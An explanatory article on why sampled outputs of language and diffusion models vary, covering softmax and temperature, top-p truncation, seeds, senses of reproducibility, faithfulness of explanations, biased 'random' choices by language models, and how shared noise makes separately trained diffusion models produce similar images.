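# Reproducing and explaining the outputs of probabilistic generative models

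## What a generative model computes, and what reproducing or explaining its output means

A generative model is a computer model that defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, such as texts or images, for any given input. Most generative models now in use are neural networks, and the software that runs them usually picks an output at random according to the distribution. Two identical requests can therefore produce different results, which makes it harder to repeat a result or explain where it came from.

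Suppose an employer sends a job application to a language model, a generative model for text, and asks whether to interview the applicant. The model returns yes. An hour later, a colleague sends the identical request and the model returns no. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an evaluation of models that score CVs, found that current language models did change their shortlists between runs on identical inputs.

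The employer might now want to reproduce the first answer or to have it explained. Doing one does little to achieve the other. A technician could rerun the request under exactly the original conditions and get the yes again, but still not know what in the application led to it.

### From an input to a distribution over texts

A neural network computes its output through a long sequence of arithmetic operations. The first layer takes numbers that represent the input, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results go into the next layer, and so on to the last. Training software sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values, running the network on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the output fit the examples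 better. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which is more than a person can follow from input to output. Large language models need billions of multiplications for each prediction.

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

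Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version in which a customer-support system has only four possible next tokens. The layers have boiled the text so far down to two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. Each candidate token has two learned numbers of its own. For "look up the order" these are 2.0 and 1.0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same kind of sum gives 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request". To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

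p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A program that always takes the most probable token will look up the order every time. A program that samples, choosing at random according to the probabilities, will deny the request about once in fifty runs.

The chosen token joins the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and the loop continues until the output is complete. The name for this is autoregressive generation: each token depends on the input and on every token before it. If x is the input and y is a whole output consisting of the tokens y_1 to y_n, then

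p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

or, for short, p(y | x) is the product over t of p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Some made-up numbers for the job application show what the product does. Suppose the model writes one word of assessment and then its verdict. The assessment is "strong" with probability 0.7 and "weak" with probability 0.3. After "strong", the verdict is yes with probability 0.8. After "weak", it is yes with probability only 0.1. The four possible outputs then have these probabilities:

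- "strong, yes": 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- "strong, no": 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- "weak, yes": 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- "weak, no": 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

Overall, the model returns yes with probability 0.59 and no with probability 0.41, so two independent runs will disagree about 48% of the time. The answer depends largely on the word before it, which was itself chosen at random.

Nobody can write out such a list for real outputs. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different texts of only twenty tokens. The software computes the probabilities for the next token exactly, or nearly so, but if a page of assessment comes before the verdict, people can in practice only estimate the overall chance of a yes, by running the request many times.

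Many image generators instead start from a grid of random numbers, which a network turns into a picture over a series of steps, guided by the request. The distribution is then over whole images, and much of the randomness is introduced before the network computes anything.

### A random draw that is also a fixed calculation

Computers rarely use physical randomness for sampling. They use a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal use this fact to give two descriptions of the same output. Let P be the probabilities that the network computes and D the decoding rule, the procedure that picks tokens from them. Before anyone has fixed the state of the random number generator, the output Y is a draw from a distribution:

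Y ~ D(P)

Now fix that state, R, along with the weights, the input, the decoding rule and the numerical environment (the hardware and software that carry out the arithmetic). The output becomes an ordinary function of these things:

Y = D(P, R)

Hydari and Iqbal compare this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to imitate a process such as the weather. A description of the simulation in general has to use probabilities, but any particular run with a known seed will give the same result again if the program and the numerical environment stay the same.

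The colleague's no in the opening case does not necessarily mean that the model was faulty or had changed, since the two requests may have used the same P and different values of R. "The model said yes" is an incomplete account because the model only gave yes a certain probability, and the random numbers then selected it.

There is some disagreement over whether to describe a language model first as a function or as a distribution. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, a polemic against making identical outputs the default goal, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) insist that language models implement conditional distributions, not fixed functions. They also describe the network as a fixed function from an input text to a distribution. The two descriptions are compatible because the function's value is a distribution. Joshi and colleagues object to the habit of substituting one output for that distribution.

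They also raise a more practical difficulty, which is deciding what counts as "the input". The employer thinks of it as the application plus the question. But a hosted service may add instructions that the employer never sees, and it usually processes the request together with other customers' requests, which can alter the rounding errors in the arithmetic. The server may be deterministic if the input includes everything on it at that moment, while each user still gets varying answers to the same request. To be certain of reproducing the first yes, the employer would need a record of the exact version of the weights, the complete text that reached the network, the decoding settings, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment, and customers of a hosted service seldom have all of these.

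### Repeating an output, a distribution or a conclusion

People use "reproducible" for at least three different things, and a result can have one of them and lack the others.

Bitwise reproducibility means that a repeated run gives exactly the same output. If the employer's log contains "strong, yes", a rerun that produces "weak, yes" fails to reproduce it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running and evaluating language models, recommends this standard for tracing bugs and for forensic audits.

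Distributional reproducibility means that repeated runs give different outputs with the same statistical properties. With the invented numbers above, a thousand runs should give about 590 yeses, and so should another thousand next week. Each count has a 95% chance of falling within about 30 of 590.

Reproducing a study's conclusion means reproducing what people infer from the outputs. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines reproducibility in general as independent investigators drawing the same conclusion by following the original documentation, even if their raw outcomes differ. For example, an auditor might run several hundred applications through the model and conclude that career gaps count against applicants. If a second auditor repeats the study and reaches the same conclusion, the finding has been reproduced, even if the model's answers differ for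 many individual applicants.

It is easy to construct cases in which these come apart:

- The employer replays the request with everything fixed and gets yes a hundred times out of a hundred. Bitwise reproducibility is perfect, but "this model considers the applicant suitable" is a fragile conclusion, because a different seed had a 41% chance of giving a no.
- Two auditors each run the request five times on an unchanged system and report the majority verdict. The distribution is identical for both. Each of them still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing mostly noes, so they can easily reach opposite conclusions.
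- A software update moves the chance of a yes from 59% to 65%. Neither the exact outputs nor the distribution carry over, and the conclusion that the model accepts this applicant more often than not is still true.

In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguished technical replicability (getting the exact published numbers under identical conditions) from statistical replicability (getting the same result with different random seeds or a different split of the data). They consider technical replicability only a small part of the purpose of reproducibility, but a necessary one, because a researcher cannot demonstrate the result at all without it.

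The vocabulary in this area is inconsistent. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2022) uses another set of terms, from Goodman and colleagues: methods, results and inferential reproducibility. The correspondences below are approximate because some terms describe whole studies and others describe single runs of a model.

| Sense | What has to match | Nearest terms elsewhere |
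|---|---|---|
| Bitwise | Every token of the output | "Outcome reproducible" (Gundersen); technical replicability (McDermott and colleagues) |
| Distributional | How often each kind of output occurs | Statistical reproducibility (*Inference for Reasoning Models*); statistical replicability (McDermott and colleagues) |
| Conclusion | What investigators infer from the outputs | "Interpretation reproducible" (Gundersen); inferential reproducibility (Goodman and colleagues) |

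Joshi and colleagues add semantic stability, under which the wording may vary as long as the meaning or the task's outcome stays the same. An employer who only cares about the verdict would probably accept that. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends naming the level of reproducibility and the test for it before the run, and treating a claim that something is "reproducible" as incomplete without them.

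### What would count as an explanation

The applicant may also have a legal interest in the reasons. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that involve high-risk AI systems, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It is harder to say what such an explanation would have to contain.

An explanation could concern a single output, such as why this application got a yes, or the model's general behaviour, such as which features of applications tend to raise the chance of a yes. *Methods Overview* calls these "local" and "global". An explanation at one level may be a poor guide to the other. For example, experience might matter a great deal on average but hardly at all for an applicant whose missing licence decides the outcome.

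There are also two ways to get an explanation. One is to build an interpretable model, whose computation people can follow directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such a model as one with constraints on its form that make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. An employer could use a points system, with two points for the licence, one for each year of experience up to five, and an interview for anyone with five points or more. The reason for any decision is then the sum of the points. The other way is to produce a post-hoc explanation of a finished model that was not built for people to understand. This explanation might be a numerical score for each part of the application, a sentence of text, or a simpler second model that imitates the original.

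A model's type does not determine whether it is transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The points system passes this test, but one with ten thousand entries fails. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observes that people explain their own decisions post hoc. A recruiter can give reasons for a decision even though nobody can inspect how the recruiter's brain reached it.

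An explanation can convince its reader and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, from faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. "The applicant has five years of relevant experience" is a very plausible reason for a yes, but it is faithful only if the experience actually led to the yes. In Rudin's example, a model that predicts reoffending may use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation model that predicts from race might match the original's predictions quite accurately, even though the original does not use race.

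Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings by inspecting the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could judge this, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish the match either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

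Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of the claim that a model is interpretable by design, and would test it as they would any post-hoc method. Every explanation simplifies and so loses something, which makes it easy to find a counterexample to any method. They therefore suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than requiring it to be perfect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that the test must be able to refute the explanation.

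These definitions were developed for models that give one prediction per input, and they are hard to apply to sampled outputs. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one assumption behind existing tests of faithfulness is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. In the opening case, the model made opposite decisions on identical inputs, so the assumption, taken literally, implies that it reasoned differently in the two runs. But if the numerical environment was also the same, the network did exactly the same arithmetic in both runs until the random draws first selected different tokens. The applicant's five years of experience were in the input both times, so they cannot explain why one run ended in yes and the other in no. At most, they can help explain why yes had a probability of 0.59 rather than, say, 0.2.

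Many current language models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text before the answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer. Unusually for an explanation, its tokens are part of the input from which the network computes the verdict, as "strong" and "weak" were in the invented example. The software also draws the chain-of-thought tokens at random.

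## How random sampling chooses the output

The same steps produce every token, whether it belongs to a chain of thought or the final answer. The network computes the logits. The decoding software divides them by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities, usually discards the least likely tokens, and draws one of the rest.

### One step of generation

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, A, B and C, and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The software divides each logit by the temperature, T, before it converts the logits into probabilities:

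p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

This is the softmax function. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so A gets 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. The same logits give different probabilities at other temperatures:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T). A is therefore 2.7 times as likely as B at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. The order of the tokens is the same at every temperature. As T approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token without a draw, as Hydari and Iqbal explain.

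The software then truncates the distribution. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, A alone has 0.665 and A and B together have 0.910, so the software drops C. It then divides the remaining probabilities by 0.910 so that they add up to one, which gives A 0.731 and B 0.269. Top-k with k = 2 would give the same result here, but if A had a probability of 0.95, top-p would keep only A, while top-k would still keep B.

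The cut-off in top-p is sharp, so a tiny difference in probability can determine whether a token is kept. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how language models choose "random" numbers, describes the same small model running on two computers. Its most probable number had almost the same probability on both, 0.579 and 0.581, but top-p at 0.95 left five possible numbers on one computer and eleven on the other.

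The draw works as if the probabilities were laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. Without truncation and at T = 1, A covers 0 to 0.665, B covers 0.665 to 0.910, and C covers the rest. The pseudo-random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.70, it falls in B's range, so B is added to the text.

Temperature affects how common each answer is, as well as how varied the answers are. In the invented job application, setting T = 0.5 raises the probability of "strong" from 0.7 to 0.845. The probability of a yes rises from 0.8 to 0.941 after "strong" and falls from 0.1 to 0.012 after "weak". Overall, the chance of an interview rises from 59% to 80%, and under greedy decoding it's 100%. An employer who lowers the temperature to get steadier answers therefore also makes the system more favourable to this applicant. Because temperature acts on each token separately,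 the original 59% alone isn't enough to calculate the new figure.

### Why long outputs almost never repeat

Two independent runs agree at a step if both choose A, both choose B or both choose C, so the probability of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ p_i². For the example at T = 1, this is 0.442 + 0.060 + 0.008, or about 0.51. It rises to 0.77 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.39 at T = 2.

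Many steps in real text are much more predictable than this. In the middle of a long name, for instance, the next token may be almost certain. So suppose that two runs agree with probability 0.99 at every step, which is what happens when the likeliest token has a probability of about 0.995. The chance that they agree on all of the first n tokens is then 0.99^n:

- After 69 tokens it is about 50%.
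- After 500 tokens, a few hundred words, it is about 0.7%.

Two 500-token texts would have an even chance of matching only if the probability of agreement at each step were about 0.9986. This assumes a constant rate, which is a simplification because real text mixes near-certain steps with steps where several tokens are plausible. Even a few of these less certain steps make a full match much less likely, since each fifty-fifty choice halves its probability.

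After the first difference, the network receives different text in each run, and may give a high probability in one run to a token that is nearly impossible in the other, so a single early draw can change everything after it. Sometimes very little changes, as when one run produces "large" and the other "big". A small difference can matter more when another program uses the text. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a model that writes a database query for active accounts in one run and for active and pending accounts in another. The queries differ by a few tokens, but the database returns different records, which then become part of the model's input.

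A standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time. Hydari and Iqbal therefore argue that two very different chains of thought are not evidence that the network tried out random lines of reasoning internally. Some applications generate several candidate answers and choose among them, but they do this by running the network repeatedly.

### What a seed fixes

A rerun with the same seed uses the same random numbers, so it reproduces the whole output if the logits and settings also match. Hydari and Iqbal's script demonstrates this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model. Both copies sample from their 50 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.8, and they should produce identical text when run with matching software on an ordinary processor.

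The same seed can give different outputs because it does not fix the probabilities. In the three-token example, the random number 0.70 selected B at T = 1. At T = 0.5, A's stretch of the line extends to 0.867, so the same number selects A. A change to the prompt, the weights or the rounding of the arithmetic can also move the boundaries. A small movement changes a draw only if the random number falls between the old boundary and the new one. This is unlikely for any single draw, but much more likely to happen at least once over hundreds of draws. A program that uses one extra random number partway through will also give every later draw a different number, even with the same seed.

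If a model looks things up, the web pages or database entries it uses can also change between runs, even when the seed stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services have offered seed settings but promised only their best effort at repeatable output, because the systems behind the service can change.

### Why designers sample, and which settings users still control

One reason not to always choose the most probable token is that the text tends to become repetitive, a finding that Hydari and Iqbal trace to Holtzman and colleagues in 2020. The same researchers proposed top-p as a compromise, which keeps some randomness but cuts off the long tail of tokens that are individually very unlikely. There are so many of these tokens that their combined probability matters. If they have 1% of the total probability at each step, a 500-token text generated without this cutoff will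 contain about five of them, and any of them could derail the text.

Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding produces A and its continuation, which have a combined probability of 0.24, although B and its continuation have a combined probability of 0.36.

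Some uses also need varied outputs. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that researchers have had language models propose many variations on a computer program and kept the best ones. Greedy decoding would keep proposing the same variation.

Sampling is still recommended for at least some reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. For Qwen3, a family of models with published weights, Gu and colleagues give the recommended settings as a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. In the three-token example, these settings would give A a probability of 0.84 and B 0.16, and rule out C. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can change the settings and set the seed.

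Customers of the large commercial services have less and less control:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning cannot be off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither setting is available for those two. It can be off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Requests with reasoning must also drop the options that return token probabilities, and the guide has no entry for a seed.
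- **Anthropic.** In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* said that Claude Opus 4.1 would not accept temperature and top-p in the same request. More recent models have gone further, according to two companies that pass customers' requests on to model providers. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Sonnet 5.

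OpenRouter adds that requests to Sonnet 5 still succeed if they include these settings, but the settings have no effect. A researcher could therefore request a temperature of zero, see no error message, and report a setting that was never applied.

### Asking a model to pick at random

Sampling by the decoder is different from asking the model to make a random choice. When someone asks for a random number from 1 to 30, the network may not give each number the same probability. If it gives 17 a probability of 0.98, a decoder that is working correctly will return 17 in about 98 runs out of 100.

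Ansari measured the network's contribution separately, without drawing any samples. The prompt asked for "a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", with N from 5 to 100. For each integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stopped immediately afterwards. Without the last factor, the probability for 1 would also include replies such as 17. The study covered 18 model families with published weights. In 15 of them, it could compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version tuned to follow instructions.

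Ansari measures bias as the share of probability that would have to move between numbers to make the distribution even. For N = 30, this ranges from 0 to 0.967. The tuned version was more biased than the base version in all 15 pairs. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, in Google's gemma-3-4b, whose tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Tuned models differed in which number they favoured. Qwen3-1.7B somewhat preferred 17 before tuning, but afterwards gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

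The tuned models did share some biases. They almost never returned 1 or N, and at N = 100 they almost never returned a multiple of ten, although the base models returned multiples of ten at close to the rate expected from uniform sampling. The base models needed a different prompt format, with two worked examples, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Still, Gu and colleagues also found base models to be much closer to uniform than tuned models when they compared the logits for the digits 0 to 9.

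Larger commercial models show the same kind of concentration. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six models for six different numbers from 1 to 49, using four wordings and the providers' default settings. There are almost 14 million possible sets of six numbers, or tickets, so only about one in 703 batches of 200 fair draws would contain a repeated ticket. Each model's most common ticket made up between 22.5% and 68.0% of its valid answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 8 different tickets in 200 answers, and half of the answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38 and 46. The wording also had a large effect. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket 8% of the time under one wording and 72% under another that mentioned a lottery. Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers had stored and reused earlier answers, which would exaggerate the effect, so this is weaker evidence about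 the models themselves than Ansari's.

Models also have trouble sampling from distributions that aren't uniform. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 problems that each called for a draw from some distribution, such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection or the output of a short random program. It posed each problem to each model 100 separate times at a temperature of 1 and compared the answers with 10,000 true draws. The criterion was lenient, since a model failed a problem only if a standard statistical test put the chance of so large a mismatch below one in ten thousand. With reasoning off, no model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 averaged about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, both below a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters. Reasoning raised the scores somewhat but did not come close to solving the problem.

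In some applications the bias does direct harm. Gu and colleagues told Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, choosing each with equal probability. They repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knows the patrol's habits will target the server it inspects least often, and so succeeds with a probability of one minus that server's share of inspections. This probability is 75% against a fair patrol, but it was between 96.6% and 99.9% against the models. The employer in the earlier example might similarly ask a model to break a tie between two applicants at random. None of these studies tested that case, but Gu and colleagues found that reordering a list of options changed which ones a model favoured, so the order of the two names could plausibly affect the choice.

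Raising the temperature did not fix this when Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and wide ranges of top-p and top-k, changing one setting at a time. For a uniform choice, statistical tests rejected the results at every setting. For a bell curve, the best result came at a temperature of 1.8, but a correct sampler would produce a mismatch that large less than once in ten million trials. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 also failed, and many replies no longer had the requested format.

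An invented example shows why. Suppose that 17 has a probability of 0.98, the other 29 valid numbers share 0.015 equally, and 50,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.005 equally. A temperature of 2 replaces the ratio between any two probabilities with its square root. 17 is then still about 44 times as likely as any other valid number, but the combined probability of the irrelevant tokens rises from 0.5% to about 90%. Keeping only the 30 most likely tokens would remove the irrelevant ones, but 17 would still have a probability of 0.6. Temperature flattens the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, and the software has no information about which tokens are valid options. If the model reasons before it answers, a high temperature also disrupts the wording of the reasoning. Truncation can't help on its own, because it only removes the less likely options. In Ansari's data, top-p at 0.95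 typically made the bias slightly worse.

A random number from outside the model works much better. Gu and colleagues put the number 0.639 into the prompt and asked for a colour from a list of seven. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly returned the fifth colour, purple. When each request included a new random number, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the tests for both uniform choices and bell curves.

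Letting the model write and run code does not reliably produce random values. The Gemini models wrote programs that called a random number generator without setting a seed, and the programs kept returning the same values. Gu and colleagues suspect that the environment running the code fixed the seed each time. Telling the model to set the seed from the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction. When the researchers asked models to make up their own seeds, those seeds were also biased.

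## Image generators and the random noise they start from

A language model uses a little randomness to choose each token. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which can get all their randomness at the start, from the grid of random numbers that the network turns into a picture.

### Learning to remove noise

Training works in the opposite direction, from pictures to noise. The training software takes a real image and mixes it with random noise:

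x_t = √(ᾱ_t) x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

- x_0 is the clean image, written as a list of pixel values, usually scaled to run from −1 to 1.
- t is the noise stage, from 0 for a clean image up to a maximum at which almost nothing of the image is left.
- ε is the noise. It has one random number for each pixel value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is a number that the designers fix in advance for each stage. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as t rises.
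- x_t is the noisy image that results.

If a pixel has the value 0.8, its noise is −0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.5, both multipliers are 0.707 and the noisy pixel is 0.707 × 0.8 − 0.707 × 0.5 = 0.212. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, the image's multiplier falls to 0.1 and the noise's rises to 0.995.

The network receives x_t and usually t, and estimates ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of this estimate. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, because anyone who knows x_t and ε can solve the formula for x_0.

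Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show that the best estimate of the clean image, measured by squared error, is the average of all these candidates, weighted by how likely each is. For a model of faces, removing all the estimated noise from pure noise in one step would give this average, a blurry, generic face. The software therefore moves only part of the way towards the estimate, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner image, and repeats. Each step narrows down the images that are still possible.

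### What a saved seed has to restore

The procedure that carries out these steps is called the sampler. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) adds fresh noise at each step, while the standard form of DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) does not.

If the network estimates the noise in the earlier pixel of 0.212 as −0.3, the corresponding clean value is 0.6. To reach a stage where ᾱ is 0.6, DDIM puts both estimates back into the noise formula and gets √0.6 × 0.6 − √0.4 × 0.3 = 0.275. DDPM keeps less of the estimated noise and replaces the rest with a new random number. With the same estimates and one common setting, its result has a mean of 0.310 and a standard deviation of 0.365, so it could easily be 0 or 0.6. In practice, DDPM takes many smaller steps, each adding less noise.

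Other deterministic samplers solve a probability-flow equation, which describes the path from noise to image as a continuous movement. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, give it for a version of the noise formula that leaves the image at full strength and adds noise with standard deviation σ:

dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p(x; σ)

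Here p(x; σ) is the distribution of images with noise of level σ added. The score, ∇ log p, points in the direction in which the probability density at x increases fastest. If D is the network's estimate of the clean image, the score is approximately (D − x)/σ², and the equation becomes dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ. As σ shrinks, x moves towards D. The equation has no random term.

With DDIM or a probability-flow solver, a saved seed only has to restore the starting noise. As with text, an exact copy also requires the same weights, prompt, settings (here including the image size) and numerical environment. With DDPM, the seed must also restore the noise added at every step, which it does if the program draws all its random numbers from one generator in the same order. Saving only the starting noise would not be enough to reproduce a DDPM image.

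Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, found that the starting noise can have little effect on the final image. They generated faces in 250 steps with a sampler that adds fresh noise, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Over 100 trials, the similarity averaged 0.91 when two runs shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. Among runs that shared the injected noise, it was 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noise. Each step removes some old noise and adds new noise, and after about 20 steps the unfinished images from these runs were already almost the same.

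They also replaced one fifth of the injected noise at a time. The final face changed most when the replaced fifth came from the middle of the process. Early on, the network's estimates were all rough, average-looking faces, and by the last fifth it had settled the main features.

Images made from the same seed can also resemble each other when the prompts differ, because the starting noise strongly influences colours and poses whatever the prompt asks for, according to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) gives examples from two versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with published weights, in which the same prompt produces a visibly good or poor image depending only on the seed. A single attractive picture therefore shows only that the prompt worked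 well with that seed.

### Different models, nearly the same picture

Two separately trained models often turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, even though each model's training starts from random weights.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, 2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs. The models differed in architecture, training method and sampler, but all the samplers were deterministic. Each model generated images from the same 10,000 grids of starting noise. The researchers measured the similarity of the images with a network designed to detect copies, and counted two images as a match if they scored above 0.6. Even the two least similar models matched on about 70% of the grids. Under a simpler test, which required pixel values to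 differ by less than 15 on average on a scale from 0 to 255, the lowest match rate for any pair of models was 68%.

These models had at least seen the same photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity faces, after filtering out duplicates:

| Images in each set | What the two networks produced from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
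| 1,000 | Images similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new faces, unlike those in either training set |

The sampler in this experiment adds fresh noise, and Emmerling and colleagues point out that both networks received the same injected noise as well as the same starting noise. In their own tests with the same pretrained networks, the injected noise accounted for almost all of the agreement. The result is often summarised as "same starting noise, same image", which leaves out the injected noise. That summary fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment better, since deterministic samplers use no noise beyond the starting noise.

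Wang and colleagues trace much of the agreement to two statistics of the training images: the mean, and the covariance, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. If a network could use nothing else, the probability-flow equation would have an exact solution. For a high initial noise level, it is approximately

x_0 ≈ μ + Σ^(1/2) ε

where μ is the average training image, Σ is the covariance matrix and ε is the starting noise, rescaled to variance 1. The noise contains a random amount of every possible pattern, such as light falling from the left. The formula multiplies each amount by how much that pattern varies among real images, then adds the average image. Two random halves of a large collection have nearly the same μ and Σ, so the same noise leads to nearly the same picture.

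To test this, they trained two types of network on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, the networks produced images that resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training image, and that also resembled the formula's prediction. When the researchers split a collection so that the two parts had different means or variances, agreement fell markedly. Shared statistics therefore matter, but the formula leaves much unexplained. Over 1,000 grids of starting noise, the theory's ranking of how much disagreement each would cause had a correlation of only 0.33 with the actual ranking, and real networks disagreed much more than the theory predicts.

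This agreement is uncommon in other image generators. Zhang and colleagues did not find it in the generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders they tested, which turn a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Wang and colleagues explain that rotating such a model's space of random inputs would change which image each input produces but not the overall distribution of images. The training data do not favor any one assignment of inputs to images. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the data distribution determines the score, and the score determines which image each starting grid becomes.

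The agreement breaks down in several situations, one of which is a shortage of training data. In Wang and colleagues' main test on faces, networks with 1,000 or fewer training images mostly copied them, so networks with different training sets produced different images. This threshold depends on the size of the network and the resolution of the images. Emmerling and colleagues did get similar images from two networks each trained on only 500 butterfly images, using DDPM with shared injected noise. However, their networks went through the training images only 50 times, which may have been too few to memorise them.

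Networks also need more data to agree on fine detail than on overall composition. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared networks trained on separate sets of at least 10,000 images each. When only faint noise was left to remove, the directions in which the two networks changed an image had a cosine similarity as low as 0.55 to 0.60. Agreement also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had models fill in a missing square in a photograph, and agreement dropped when they compared a convolutional network with a transformer, another common architecture. The match rate between the two types stayed above 50% for one photograph but was below 30% for another.

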